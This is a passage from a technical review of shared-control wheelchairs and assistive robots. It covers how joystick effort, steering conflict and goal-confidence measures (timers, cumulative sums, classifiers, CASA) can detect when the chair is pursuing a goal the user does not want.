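Urdiales and colleagues want a high intervention level, because they regard it as cooperation and fear that patients who do too little will lose abilities they still have, but Xu and colleagues treat a high control percentage as a burden. The two figures can't be compared directly, because one is a share of time and the other is based on how often people used the stick. A detection threshold set for one chair therefore could not be used on the other.

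Results also varied between individuals, ranging from 19.8% to 86.8% when the CoNav Chair's volunteers drove the same corridor by joystick alone. They used the stick of a game controller, which may not represent how people use a wheelchair joystick.

The number of inputs depends on what counts as one. If the software counts every change in the stick's reading, a single slow sweep to the left may add dozens. Ghorbel and colleagues plot inputs per minute on a scale that runs to 800, or more than a dozen a second, and inputs that frequent can hardly all be separate decisions. When driving with assistance, their four participants who had trained with it used fewer inputs than the four who had trained without it, so practice also affects the count. In a further trial, three people picked their own goal on a map and let the chair drive there, giving commands if it got stuck. They still averaged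 19.97 commands a minute.

*Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) provides evidence that input counts track how hard people find a task. Twenty people, 8 of them with spinal cord injuries, used a robot arm to do household tasks such as pouring cereal and unscrewing a jar lid. Each person used a three-axis joystick, a sip-and-puff straw and a headrest with switches, except for two who each had to leave out one device. They then rated how difficult each task had been. Faster input correlated with greater difficulty (0.42 among the injured participants and 0.45 among the others), and smoother input with less difficulty (−0.37 and −0.48).

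These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.42 means that input rate accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in difficulty ratings. Input rate also depended strongly on which device the person was using. Heart rate variability, which the researchers recorded as a possible sign of strain, showed no correlation with difficulty.

### Inferring the force of the hand

Force seems the most direct measure of effort, and a few devices sense it, such as the push handles on Kille and colleagues' chair. On an ordinary sprung joystick, measuring force adds little to measuring deflection, because when the stick is still, the hand's torque (turning force) equals the spring's, which depends only on the angle.

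The angle of a force-feedback joystick doesn't by itself show how hard the hand is pushing, because the motors also push the stick. Suppose the stick is still, leaning 10 degrees to the left, and the spring pulls it back with 0.02 newton-metres per degree, or 0.2 newton-metres in total. If the motors are off, the hand is pushing left with 0.2 newton-metres. If the motors push right with 0.15, the hand must be pushing left with 0.35. If the motors push left with 0.2, the hand is supplying nothing and may only be resting on the stick.

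Nguyen and colleagues work this out while the stick is moving, using the equation

J · θ″ = T_hand + T_motor − K · θ − B · θ′

Here θ is the angle of the stick, θ′ its angular speed and θ″ its angular acceleration. J, K and B are the inertia, stiffness and damping of the hand and stick together. The software reads the angle from a sensor and knows the motor torque because it commands it. It could solve for the hand's torque directly, but it would have to calculate the acceleration from small differences between successive angle readings, which magnifies the noise in the sensor. Instead it uses an observer, a program that runs a model of the stick alongside the real one and corrects the model whenever the two drift apart:

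1. The observer keeps running estimates of the stick's angle, its speed and the torque of the hand.
2. It uses the equation, the known motor torque and its current estimate of the hand's torque to predict the angle a moment later.
3. It subtracts the predicted angle from the measured one.
4. If the stick has gone further left than predicted, the hand must be pushing left harder than estimated. The observer corrects the angle and speed in proportion to the error, and moves the torque estimate to the left a little for as long as the error lasts.

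Nguyen and colleagues' simulator repeats this every hundredth of a second. When prediction and measurement match, the torque estimate stops changing. The method assumes that the hand's torque changes slowly compared with the observer's corrections, so the estimate lags behind a sudden jab. Larger corrections reduce the lag but let through more sensor noise, and this trade-off limited the team's estimates of the user's desired speed.

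The measured part of the pattern is plausible. The participant supplied only about half as much torque with the motors helping as without, and even less when the researchers set the motors to help more. However, the study had no force sensor to check these torque estimates against. The researchers note that faulty sensors would make the estimates unreliable, and the recorded angles were already somewhat biased, especially on the forward axis.

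Two further problems make a wrong goal harder to detect. The stiffness and damping in the equation include the user's hand and change when the user grips harder, so an observer with fixed values may register a tighter grip as a push. The observers also restart from zero whenever the chair switches between normal assistance and obstacle avoidance, so the torque estimate drops to zero even if the user is still pushing, and has to build up again.

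### Measuring irregular input

Another family of measures asks how predictable the stick's movements are. Ghorbel and colleagues adapted behavioural entropy from research on drivers, which treats unpredictable steering as a sign of a heavy mental workload. The software predicts the next joystick reading J from the last three:

predicted J(t) = 2.5 · J(t−1) − 2 · J(t−2) + 0.5 · J(t−3)

The formula predicts the stick's next position from its current position, speed and change of speed. After turning commands of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it predicts 0.4. The error is zero if the user moves the stick to 0.4, and −0.6 if the user snaps it back to −0.2.

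The software collects these errors over the drive and sorts them into bins. The width of the bins depends on the person: it is the value, here called e90, that 90% of that person's errors stay within, on either side of zero. With 2N + 1 bins (the boundaries as printed make one more), and p the share of errors in each bin, the entropy is

H = −Σ p · log p

The base of the logarithm is the number of bins, so H is 0 when every error falls into one bin and 1 when the errors are spread evenly over all of them. If three bins hold 80%, 10% and 10% of the errors, H is 0.58.

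Four women and four men from the university community, none of whom had used the SmartWheeler before, drove it in a test that used this measure. Each did ten tasks from a standard wheelchair skills test, once by joystick alone and once with shared control, while answering arithmetic questions. The tasks included reversing for three metres, parking 20 centimetres from a table or wall, and passing through a doorway one metre wide. Mean entropy was 52.46 in manual driving and 48.25 with assistance, and every participant's entropy was lower with assistance. Average collisions per person fell from 2.25 in manual driving to none with assistance, and the number of questions answered per minute rose from 12.71 to 14.82.

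Differences between people were larger than the effect of the assistance. Manual entropy ranged from 48.45 to 58.99, and one participant scored 52.1 with assistance, higher than another scored without it. A chair that used one fixed threshold for everyone would misclassify some people's ordinary driving as struggling.

The entropy measure can also mislead because its bins widen with e90. Unless the same e90 sets the bins for both modes, entropy can fall while the stick's movements become less predictable. The researchers list e90 for two participants, and a lower value means smoother driving. On the turning axis, it was 0.149 without assistance and 0.223 with it for one participant, and 0.064 and 0.135 for the other. By this figure, both steered less smoothly with assistance.

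On average, participants still mildly preferred manual driving. They felt more in control, and the chair was faster without assistance. Ghorbel and colleagues add that participants had little practice and that the software's choices sometimes differed from what the person would have done. Some participants wanted the chair to explain its choices, especially when its goal or direction differed from their command. A chair can therefore reduce the work of driving and still make choices its user dislikes, so low effort is poor evidence that the user agrees with the goal.

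For detecting a wrong goal, the larger weakness of entropy is that it misses steady opposition, which is perfectly predictable. If a user holds the stick hard left at 0.8, every reading is 0.8, the formula predicts 0.8, and the error is zero. Entropy responds to jabs at the stick and deflection responds to steady pushing, so a detector that uses only one of them will miss the people who do the other.

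### When effort counts as rising

The same effort reading may be one person's normal driving and another's struggle, so the software needs a baseline for each person and a trend over time to tell whether effort is rising. The baseline should be measured with the same joystick and level of assistance, and in a similar place, because doorways take more effort than corridors.

In *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics*, Gillham and colleagues (2018) looked for features of joystick input that could be used to adapt driving assistance. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the 14 powered wheelchair users in that study took about 60 seconds to cover a 10.5-metre course, or under 0.2 metres per second, and compared the course to the difficulties of their daily lives. Someone making 20 inputs a minute at that speed makes about two per metre, while someone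 driving twice as fast at the same input rate makes only about one. The software has to count inputs consistently per minute or per metre, or a change of speed will look like a change of effort.

For the trend, Nejati Javaremi and Argall use a running average that suits a chair because the software can update it as the user drives. After each input, the new average is

f_new = λ · Y + (1 − λ) · f_old

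Y is the mean input rate over the last ten inputs, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the average gives to the newest value of Y. Comparing two averages with different values of λ shows whether the input rate is rising or falling. Suppose a user normally makes 20 inputs a minute, the chair turns towards the wrong door, and Y jumps to 60 and stays there. After five updates, an average with λ = 0.3 has reached 53 and one with λ = 0.05 has reached 29. The gap between them shows that effort is rising.

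The slow average reaches 57 after fifty updates, which take under a minute at that rate. By then the gap has almost closed, and the software treats steering against the chair as the user's normal driving. To prevent this, the slow average should stop updating while disagreement is high.

Nejati Javaremi and Argall suggest that a robot could treat faster or less smooth input as a cue to increase or modify its assistance. That is sensible if the task has become harder. But if the user is working harder because the chair has the wrong goal, more assistance reduces the user's authority and makes them work harder still. The software can't distinguish these cases from effort alone, so it also has to consider which way the user is pushing the joystick. Rising effort with little disagreement suggests that the user needs help, while rising effort against the goal-seeking command is a reason to doubt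 the goal.

### Where effort measures fail

Deflection can't increase once the stick reaches the end of its travel. In the earlier calculation, a user with α = 0.375 has to hold the stick at its limit just to keep the chair from turning, and the reading is 1.0 however hard they push. The torque observer doesn't solve this. Once the stick rests against its stop (at 20 degrees on Nguyen and colleagues' joystick), the stop also pushes back, but the equation has no term for that force. Because the angle stays constant, the estimate does too.

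If weakness keeps a user from pushing the joystick more than halfway, the software will record 0.5 even when they object as hard as they can. Dividing by the person's own maximum corrects this until that maximum changes. Nejati Javaremi and Argall point out that the help a person needs can vary during a day because of pain or fatigue, and how far they can push probably varies too.

Fatigue can also reverse the trend. A user who has fought the chair for half a minute may push less because their arm is tired, and the falling reading looks like agreement. If the software treats every fall in effort as the end of a disagreement, it will miss continuing disagreement from the users who have the most trouble sustaining effort.

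Some people with very weak muscles use joysticks that need only a tiny force and a few millimetres of travel. These joysticks compress the whole range of effort into a small signal, close to the sensor's noise, and a slight movement can send the stick to its limit. Headrest switches don't measure how hard the user presses at all. For these users, the software has to rely on the direction, frequency and duration of the input.

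## Deciding that a disagreement has become a conflict

The duration of a disagreement matters for every user, because almost everyone occasionally steers against the chair for a moment when cutting a corner, hitting a bump in the floor or having a hand spasm. If the chair treats each of these moments as a goal conflict, it will keep withdrawing help the user wants, but if it waits too long, it will take the user to the wrong door. The software needs a rule for deciding from a series of disagreement readings whether there is a conflict.

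### A threshold and a timer

The only published rule of this kind for a wheelchair joystick seems to be the one by Nguyen and colleagues, who remark that researchers often neglect such conflicts. Their software compares the torque of the user's hand, which it estimates from the stick's movement, with the torque of the motors in the stick. It declares a conflict when three conditions hold:

1. The two torques point in opposite directions: T_hand × T_motor < 0.
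2. They differ by more than a threshold: |T_motor − T_hand| > T_cf.
3. Conditions 1 and 2 last longer than a set time, t_thr.

As written, the first two conditions must hold on the forward and turning axes at once. The researchers set T_cf to 0.2 and the dwell time, t_thr, to 1.5 seconds. They write only that they determined both values empirically.

The reported torque threshold is 0.2 newtons, but newtons measure force, and torque is measured in newton-metres. If the user grips the stick 5 centimetres above its pivot, a torque of 0.2 newton-metres takes a push of 4 newtons, about the weight of 400 grams, while a push of 0.2 newtons is about the weight of 20 grams. Anyone who wants to reuse the threshold has to find out which unit the software used.

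The second condition can also hold when the user applies very little torque. When two torques oppose each other, the difference between them is the sum of their sizes. If the motors push right with 0.19 and the hand pushes left with 0.02, the difference is 0.21 and the condition holds, although the hand supplies only about a tenth of it. A hand resting on the stick and passively resisting the motors might be enough. A separate minimum for the hand's torque would prevent this.

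Requiring opposition on both axes works for a dispute over an obstacle, where the chair tries to slow down and turn and the user resists both, but not for a wrong goal. If the user steers toward a door on the left while the chair heads for one on the right, both are still driving forward. Their forward torques agree, so the timer never starts, however hard the user steers left. Detecting goal conflicts would require judging the turning axis separately.

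### One test with a hidden obstacle

Nguyen and colleagues tested the rule in a virtual-reality wheelchair simulator with a real force-feedback joystick. They refer throughout to "the participant", so it seems only one person drove. The participant repeated a route from an earlier run. The researchers had added an obstacle that the software could detect but the participant could not see, so that the two would have different information about the same place.

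The software switched on its avoidance motors four times, at 7.7, 14, 22.5 and 29 seconds. The first three times, the participant opposed them only on the forward axis, where they were slowing the chair, and the software detected no conflict. The fourth time, the chair had reached the hidden obstacle, and the motors pushed the stick with growing force towards a route around it. The participant held to the original route, so the software confirmed a conflict and yielded to the participant.

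Opposition alone therefore didn't trigger the rule, but the test can't show how much the 1.5-second timer contributed. Nguyen and colleagues explain the three non-conflicts by saying that the risk of collision had passed and the software had returned to its normal assistance. Under the printed rule, the agreement on the turning axis would have ruled out a conflict anyway. Either reason would have been enough without the timer.

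The one confirmed conflict was over a path around an obstacle, not a destination, because this chair has no destination of its own and looks for conflicts only while it is avoiding something. The participant also opposed the chair out of ignorance, and the software was right about the obstacle. In a goal conflict the user is right, so this single detection is weak evidence that the same rule and the same two numbers would work there.

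### What waiting costs

The chair keeps moving during a dwell time. At 0.3 metres per second, the top of the speed range for which Nguyen and colleagues designed their estimator, it covers 0.45 metres in 1.5 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, it covers 2.25 metres. Carlson and Demiris's chair starts assisting about 1.6 metres from a doorway, if its distances are in metres, so at that speed it would reach the doorway before a 1.5-second wait ended. A chair turning at 0.3 radians per second would also swing about 26 degrees in that time, and the user would then have to undo the swing.

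The user's wait is longer than the dwell time because it also includes the time they take to notice that the chair is going the wrong way, their reaction time and the lag in the torque estimate.

The 1.5-second timer also fits poorly with Nguyen and colleagues' collision check. The check looks only 1 to 1.5 seconds ahead, because they argue that users can change their path within a second and that a collision predicted five seconds ahead means little. If the user starts resisting when the check gives its warning, the timer takes up the whole warning period unless the chair slows down or turns, as it did in the test. And if users can change their minds within a second, their intention can change before the timer runs out.

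Cars leave much less time to wait. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator at 50 kilometres per hour, a speed at which a car travels about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds. In each automated drive, the system steered towards a collision with a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent it. In one of the two modes, traded control, the automation gave up all its authority as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres to the wheel, with no dwell time.

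### Adding up the evidence

A timer has another weakness, which is that it starts again from zero whenever the disagreement dips. An accumulator avoids this by keeping a running total. After each reading it computes

S = max(0, S + d − k)

where d is the current disagreement, k is an allowance for ordinary disagreement, and S is the total so far. A reading above k raises the total, a reading below k lowers it, and the total never falls below 0. The software raises an alarm when S reaches a set level.

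Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Time Constant* (2024), a paper on industrial control systems, uses it to watch how long actuators take to switch on or off, with a separate total for each device and each direction of change. The allowance lets each total drift back to 0 under normal conditions. A wheelchair could likewise keep separate totals for objections to the left and to the right. A tremor that swings the stick both ways would then mostly cancel out, while a steady push to one side would add up.

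Suppose the software takes 10 readings a second, with k = 0.3 and an alarm at S = 3. A steady disagreement of 0.8 adds 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 to the total at each reading, so the alarm comes after six readings, or 0.6 seconds. If every fifth reading drops to 0.1 because the user's hand slips or shakes, the total goes 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 1.8, 2.3, 2.8, 3.3, and the alarm comes after 0.8 seconds. A 1.5-second timer that requires a disagreement of at least 0.5 restarts at every dip and never finishes.

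| Disagreement | 1.5-second timer | Accumulator |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 0.8 | 1.5 s | 0.6 s |
| 0.8, with every fifth reading at 0.1 | never | 0.8 s |
| Half-second pushes at 0.8, with one second at 0.1 between them | never | 2.0 s, on the second push |
| Steady at 0.4 | never | 3.0 s |
| Steady at 0.2 | never | never |
| One half-second jab at 2.0 | never | 0.2 s |

The accumulator is faster in the first row only because its alarm level is low. With the alarm level at 7.5, it would take 1.5 seconds to respond to a steady 0.8, the same as the timer. It would still detect the conflict after 2.1 seconds when the user's hand slips, which the timer would miss. People with weak or unsteady hands benefit most from the accumulator because they are least able to hold an unbroken push.

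The timer does better in the last row, because a single spasm that throws the stick to its limit sets off the accumulator within two readings. A simple remedy is to cap d so that no reading counts for more than 0.8. The alarm then takes at least 0.6 seconds to trigger.

No wheelchair study seems to have used an accumulator to detect conflict, and none of the work described below on carrying objects with robots or on driver steering uses one. The figures in the table were calculated, not measured from users.

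### False alarms against delay

Every setting that makes the alarm more reliable also delays it. At a steady disagreement of 0.8, raising the alarm level from 3 to 6 lengthens the wait from 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. Raising k from 0.3 to 0.5 instead lengthens it to 1 second, and disagreement below 0.5 then never triggers the alarm.

A shorter wait can cause far more false alarms. If a satisfied user's readings look like disagreement 30% of the time by chance, each independent of the last, a half-second timer would give a false alarm about once a minute. A one-second timer would give one about every seven hours of driving, and a 1.5-second timer one in months.

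Real readings a tenth of a second apart aren't independent, though, because a person who cuts a corner keeps cutting it for a while. If the same 30% came in half-second stretches, the 1.5-second timer would give a false alarm about every 26 seconds. To choose a dwell time, a designer needs to know how long ordinary disagreements last, which can't be worked out from the average disagreement that wheelchair studies have reported.

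The allowance k raises a similar problem. It is usually set halfway between the normal level of disagreement and the level the alarm should catch. Patients in the Rome trial by Urdiales and colleagues disagreed with their chair by about 25 degrees on average when both had the same destination. If a wrong goal typically produced 85 degrees, k would be 55, and with an alarm level of 300 degrees the accumulator would detect a wrong goal in one second. But the standard deviation in Rome was 23 degrees. A patient two standard deviations above the average would disagree by about 71 degrees in normal driving and set off the alarm about two seconds into every trip, so k has to be set from each user's own driving.

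The amount of disagreement that counts as a conflict may also have to vary with location. Kille and colleagues start from the observation that a person's path differs from one trip to the next, and one of their assistance modes assists only where this variation affects the task. A detector could likewise allow more disagreement in an open hallway than near a doorway. However, obstacle avoidance is also most active near doorways, and its corrections would have to be excluded from the measured disagreement.

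When a bare threshold is too sensitive, people can switch off the automation by accident. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) reports this among Tesla users, whose partly automated cars require them to nudge the wheel to prove they are paying attention. A nudge that is slightly too strong ends the assistance, sometimes in the middle of a bend. One driver explained that if the car jerks the wheel while your hands are on it, you disengage the system without meaning to. Another hovered a hand above the wheel during turns to avoid this.

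Both reactions could appear on a wheelchair with a force-feedback joystick. When the motors move the stick suddenly, a relaxed hand resists passively, and the software may classify this resistance as an objection. Users who learn that touching the stick cancels the help may take their hand off it, leaving them unable to object when the goal really is wrong.

Car regulators require a threshold but don't specify its size. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems. A steering clause reproduced in Law Insider's *System override* lets the driver override the system once the input exceeds "a reasonable threshold designed to prevent unintentional override". The manufacturer must demonstrate its thresholds to the technical service that assesses the vehicle and explain any variation in them. Wheelchair makers could do the same, which would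 at least show how they arrived at thresholds now described only as "determined empirically".

An experiment with monkeys shows the harm of deciding too late. *Robot Trajectron V2* describes an "action-noise dilemma", in which a controller has to tell a deliberate change of intent from a passing deviation in the signal. The researchers had monkeys steer through a brain implant and sometimes moved the target during the movement. The monkeys reached it in 79.7% of trials when they steered directly and in 67.4% when the software assisted. If a monkey changed direction late, the software had often already settled on the old target, and its corrections could override the new steering.

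That experiment does not seem to have used a separate conflict detector, so its result is not evidence about the best dwell time. It does show that assistance can be worse than no assistance when the user's intent changes and the software responds too late.

### Different conditions for starting and ending

If the software uses a single threshold to declare a conflict and to end it, a disagreement that hovers around the threshold will switch the assistance on and off repeatedly. The standard remedy is hysteresis, which sets a lower threshold for ending a conflict than for declaring one. The software might declare a conflict when S reaches 3 and end it only when S is back at 0. With calm readings of 0.1, the return to 0 takes 1.5 seconds.

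The software then also has to cap S. After five seconds of steady pushing at 0.8, an uncapped S would reach 25 and take 12.5 seconds of calm steering to clear. Capping S at the alarm level avoids this long delay.

In George and colleagues' car simulator, the automation yields as soon as the driver's torque passes 0.2 newton-metres, and it begins to return, gradually, only after the torque has stayed below that level for more than one second. Under Nguyen and colleagues' rule, by contrast, the user must push for 1.5 seconds before the chair gives way. Yielding at once is sensible when missing a driver's objection may be fatal. A wheelchair moving slowly through a room can wait a little, particularly if sudden loss of assistance would make it lurch.

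Neither arrangement solves a problem specific to wrong goals. Once the chair stops pulling towards the wrong door, the user no longer has to push against it, so the disagreement disappears. The software then treats the conflict as over, and the chair starts pulling towards the wrong door again.

Nguyen and colleagues use a stored flag to avoid this cycle during obstacle avoidance. After a confirmed conflict, the software doesn't resume avoidance until the predicted collision has disappeared, even if the user has stopped resisting. When the chair has the wrong goal, there is no such event, so the software would need other grounds for ending the conflict, such as new evidence about where the user is going. A drop in the user's effort should not be enough.

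One driving study gives some reason to treat steering conflict as a sign that the vehicle has misunderstood the driver. George and colleagues measured conflict as the product of the driver's and the automation's torques when these opposed each other and exceeded 0.2 newton-metres. The more conflict there was in a drive, the less the drivers agreed that the vehicle had understood their intentions (standardized slope −0.34, p = 0.001).

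But in an exploratory analysis of the other mode, in which driver and automation steered together, more conflict seemed to go with a stronger feeling of control. Some opposition may therefore come from a person who is steering successfully. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from a university community, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

### Learning to recognise conflict from force

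All the rules so far depend on someone choosing thresholds, whereas a classifier learns the boundary from examples. Al-Saadi, Hamad and colleagues trained one for a person and a robot arm carrying a 2.5-kilogram box together (*Resolving Conflicts During Human-Robot Co-Manipulation*, 2023). It identifies whether the partners are working in harmony, disagreeing about the direction of the target, or disagreeing about where to stop along the way.

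This is closer to a goal conflict than the wheelchair test was, because the robot actually has the wrong destination. Sensors at both ends of the box measured the forces and torques of the person and the robot 125 times a second. The software computed 30 features from these measurements, including how much of each partner's force contributed to the shared motion and how much cancelled out. The classifier was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees.

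Eight people each carried the box 32 times. The researchers created conflicts by giving the robot a target regardless of the person's, and in some trials they changed the person's target partway through. They trained the classifier on 24 trials from each person and tested it on that person's remaining eight trials. Its accuracy was 88.82%, but because the test trials came from the same eight people, this figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would work on someone new.

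The robot filters out momentary errors by acting on the most frequent of the classifier's last 20 answers, updating this choice every 10 answers. If the classifier gives an answer for every sensor reading, 20 answers take 0.16 seconds, about a tenth of the wheelchair rule's dwell time. Like an accumulator, the vote tolerates a few contrary readings. In the examples the researchers show, it removed several wrong answers at the start of a movement.

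In the force records, the robot sometimes pushed against the direction of motion while the person pushed along it, even when the two were working in harmony. Al-Saadi and colleagues attribute this to the delay in each partner's reaction to the other. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (2020), a simulation of a driver and an automated steering system, uses only the signs of the two intentions to separate cooperation from conflict. With real people, a rule like that might raise an alarm during ordinary teamwork.

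Al-Saadi and colleagues conclude that simple rules are hard to write for such complicated signals, but leave the direct comparison with a rule-based detector to future work.

In a second experiment, six people carried the box with three versions of the robot. With the version that detected conflicts and then followed the person, they used 30.6% less force on average than with a robot that held to its own target, and 42.65% less than with a robot that only followed. The reduction in mechanical power compared with the robot that held to its own target was much smaller, at 4.94%.

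The pattern in which the person wants to stop early can also occur on a wheelchair. A user may want the desk just before the door, and pull back on the joystick while the chair keeps driving towards the door. A detector that judged only turning would fix the weakness in the wheelchair rule but miss this conflict. A detector that included the forward axis would have to distinguish a user who wants to stop from one who only wants to slow down.

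A different persistence test could use the direction of the push. *Resolving Conflicts* also tests whether the direction of the person's force has settled, requiring an average deviation from the mean direction of no more than 0.08 radians (about 5 degrees) over 30 readings. A wheelchair could apply the same test to the joystick. *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) offers some support for this. When a person briefly pushed, pulled and tapped a moving robot arm, the estimated direction of force stayed consistent within each contact while its strength rose and fell. A steady direction might therefore identify a deliberate objection sooner than a steady strength would, though it couldn't by itself show what the person was objecting to.

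The size of the force might help tell a wrong destination from a disputed path. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) distinguishes steering conflicts over the manoeuvre from those over the trajectory, which is roughly the difference between what to do and how to do it. In its simulations, the two kinds of conflict put different loads on the driver's joints. Nobody seems to have tried to use force to make this distinction on a wheelchair.

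Any method based on force has to wait for the user to push. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review of physical contact between people and robots, notes that this can make the response sluggish or demand unnecessary effort from the person, and that intent is hard to separate from disturbances in the environment. In driving research, *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (2026) avoids having to decide whether a conflict exists by treating a driver's use of the pedals during overtaking as a conflict that has already happened. It learns from this how the driver likes to accelerate, so that the car can prevent the next conflict. Its classifier sorts acceleration styles and doesn't detect conflict.

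No tests of these detectors with disabled users have been reported. Nguyen and colleagues plan trials with disabled people on a full-scale simulator. Participants in the box-carrying study were mostly in their twenties, with no disabilities mentioned. A classifier trained on people with steady hands may mistake a tremor for a conflict or miss a weak objection. Retraining it for wheelchair users would require recordings of real goal conflicts, and collecting them with the box-carrying method would mean deliberately sending the chair to places its users don't want to go.

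## Checking whether any known goal explains the user's input

Timers and accumulators compare the user's command with the computer's, so they can show that the two disagree but not what the user wants instead. The user may be heading for another door on the chair's list, and the chair can then switch to that goal. If the user wants a place that isn't on the list, every goal the chair could switch to is wrong. To distinguish these cases, the software needs to measure how well each goal explains the user's driving on its own, without comparing it to the other goals. This measure is called the situational confidence, β.

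### Why a chair can be almost certain of the wrong goal

Because the belief always sums to 1 over the listed goals, a goal that fits the user's inputs badly can seem almost certain if the others fit worse. Suppose the list contains only the kitchen and the bedroom, but the user is heading for the balcony. The inputs fit both goals badly, but they fit the kitchen slightly better. If each input is 1.8 times as likely from someone going to the kitchen as from someone going to the bedroom, ten inputs raise the odds from even to 1.8¹⁰, about 357 to 1. The belief in the kitchen is then 99.7%, and it keeps rising while the user steers for the balcony.

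In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) moved a simulated robot arm along the best path to a place that was not one of its two listed goals. The system's belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1, which cut the user's authority to 0 under a rule that set it from the belief. (The printed formula for this rule gives the user full authority when the belief is 1, so it probably describes the computer's share.) The researchers argue that any other rule based on the belief would also have assisted towards the wrong goal.

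### From a path to a confidence

Their own method, Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA), estimates β for each goal in five steps:

1. The designer gives every goal a cost function, which puts a price on any path. If the goal is a place, the cost can be the distance to it, added up over the path.
2. The software assumes a noisily rational user, who tends to choose cheap paths but doesn't always manage it. The probability of a path is proportional to e^(−β · cost). When β is large, only the cheapest paths are likely, and when β is close to 0, all paths are about equally likely.
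3. The software works out the excess cost, E, of the path so far. This is the cost of the path already travelled, plus the cheapest cost of finishing from here, minus the cheapest cost of the whole trip from the start. A user who has made no detour has an excess cost of 0.
4. For each goal, it finds the β that makes the user's path most likely. With t time steps and k command dimensions, the probability of the path is roughly proportional to β^(tk/2) · e^(−βE). As β grows, the first factor rises and the second falls, and their product peaks at β = t · k / (2E).
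5. It blends the user's command with a command towards the most probable goal, and sets the user's authority to α = min(1, 1/β).

Zurek and colleagues add a constant, λ, to step 4, to represent a prior assumption that high values of β are unlikely:

β = t · k / (2(λ + E))

Including t accounts for small errors adding up over a long trip. The constant λ keeps β finite on a perfect path and makes the computer wait for more evidence before it takes over.

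Suppose the user of the chair above has been driving for ten time steps (t = 10) with a joystick that controls speed and turning rate (k = 2), and λ is 1. The excess cost is 20 for the kitchen and 26 for the bedroom. If β is fixed at 1, as in most shared control systems that infer goals, the odds in favour of the kitchen are e⁶, or about 403 to 1, and the belief in the kitchen is 99.75%. This calculation leaves out a correction that Zurek and colleagues include for the shape of each cost function. The estimated β for the kitchen is 20 / (2 × 21) = 0.48, so 1/β is above 1 and the user keeps full control. The estimated β for the bedroom is even lower, at 0.37.

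If the user had driven almost straight to the kitchen, with an excess cost of 1, β would be 5 and the user's share 0.2. Here are the results for other excess costs, with t, k and λ unchanged:

| Excess cost of the most probable goal | β | User authority α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 1 |

The software can also use β to decide whether the user's goal is missing from its list. It assumes the goal is missing if β is below a threshold for every goal on the list.

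The excess cost contains information that the belief lacks. If the cost is path length, the distance already driven is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the software normalises. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) describes a simpler formula that ranks goals using only the start and the latest position. A user who drove three metres straight to a spot and one who circled for thirty metres before reaching it would therefore produce the same belief, but the extra 27 metres raise the excess cost of every goal and so lower every β.

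The threshold of β = 1, above which the computer takes a share of control, is arbitrary because β depends on the units of cost. If the designer multiplied all costs by ten, the excess cost of 1 would become 10, β would fall from 5 to 0.91, and a user driving almost straight to the kitchen would get no help. The designer therefore has to use recordings of people driving to known goals to scale the costs or to choose λ and the threshold.

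### What happened when people used it

Eleven people from a campus community, ten of them men and all aged 20 to 30, tried CASA on a simulated seven-joint arm that they steered with eight keys, because the COVID-19 pandemic ruled out a study with a physical robot. Each person also steered the arm without assistance and, separately, with policy blending, an established method that fixes β at 1 and gives the computer more control the closer the arm gets to the predicted goal. Participants saw a reference path before each task. Zurek and colleagues measured effort as the number of keys pressed and error as the sum of squared differences from that path.

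When the user's goal was on the list of known goals, CASA required significantly less effort than no assistance (p < 0.0001) and produced less error (p = 0.0013). It was also no worse than policy blending, within small margins, so checking whether the goal fit the user's input did little to hinder users.

Two further tasks, reaching an unlisted place and pouring from a cup at an unlisted spot, had no matching goal on the list. Across both, CASA required less effort (p = 0.0005) and produced less error (p = 0.005) than policy blending. Its results were practically the same as with no assistance, because its low β left the user in control. Policy blending pulled the arm towards a listed goal near the user's path, so users had to work against it.

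On the pouring task, policy blending produced the smoothest movement, apparently because it forced the arm to the wrong place and kept people from pouring. Smooth movement is therefore poor evidence that a wheelchair has the right goal. Participants gave every method low ratings on tasks whose goals were not on the robot's list, including CASA before it learned the new goals from demonstrations. They rated how well the robot understood them and how useful its help was, so a robot that gave no help was unlikely to score well.

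### Users who look as if they have a new goal

The main weakness is that β can't distinguish a new goal from poor control. Zurek and colleagues write that their estimates tolerated some suboptimal steering, but that an extremely noisy user with a known goal might appear to be doing something new. In the example, a tremor that adds 1 to the excess cost at each step brings it to 10 after ten steps. β is then 0.91, and the user has to drive without assistance.

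This takes assistance away from the users who need it most. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes the opposite strategy, in which the system increases its control if the user takes too long or gives erratic commands.

As with effort, a baseline for each person would help. The software could record their β on trips with a confirmed destination and look for drops below their normal level. Researchers who infer goals from movement already adjust β similarly. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) tunes it to how well the observed agent seems to choose its actions. But a personal baseline would miss a new goal whenever the person's input strayed from the best input for a known goal by less than their usual error.

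The opposite error is also possible. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), on which CASA builds, warns that a robot may explain the input fairly well with the wrong hypotheses and mistake the misfit for slight noise. A chair is likely to make this error when the missing goal is close to a listed one. If the user wants a noticeboard half a metre beyond the kitchen door, their path is almost optimal for reaching the door until the chair gets there, so β stays high until then.

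### Tests on physical arms

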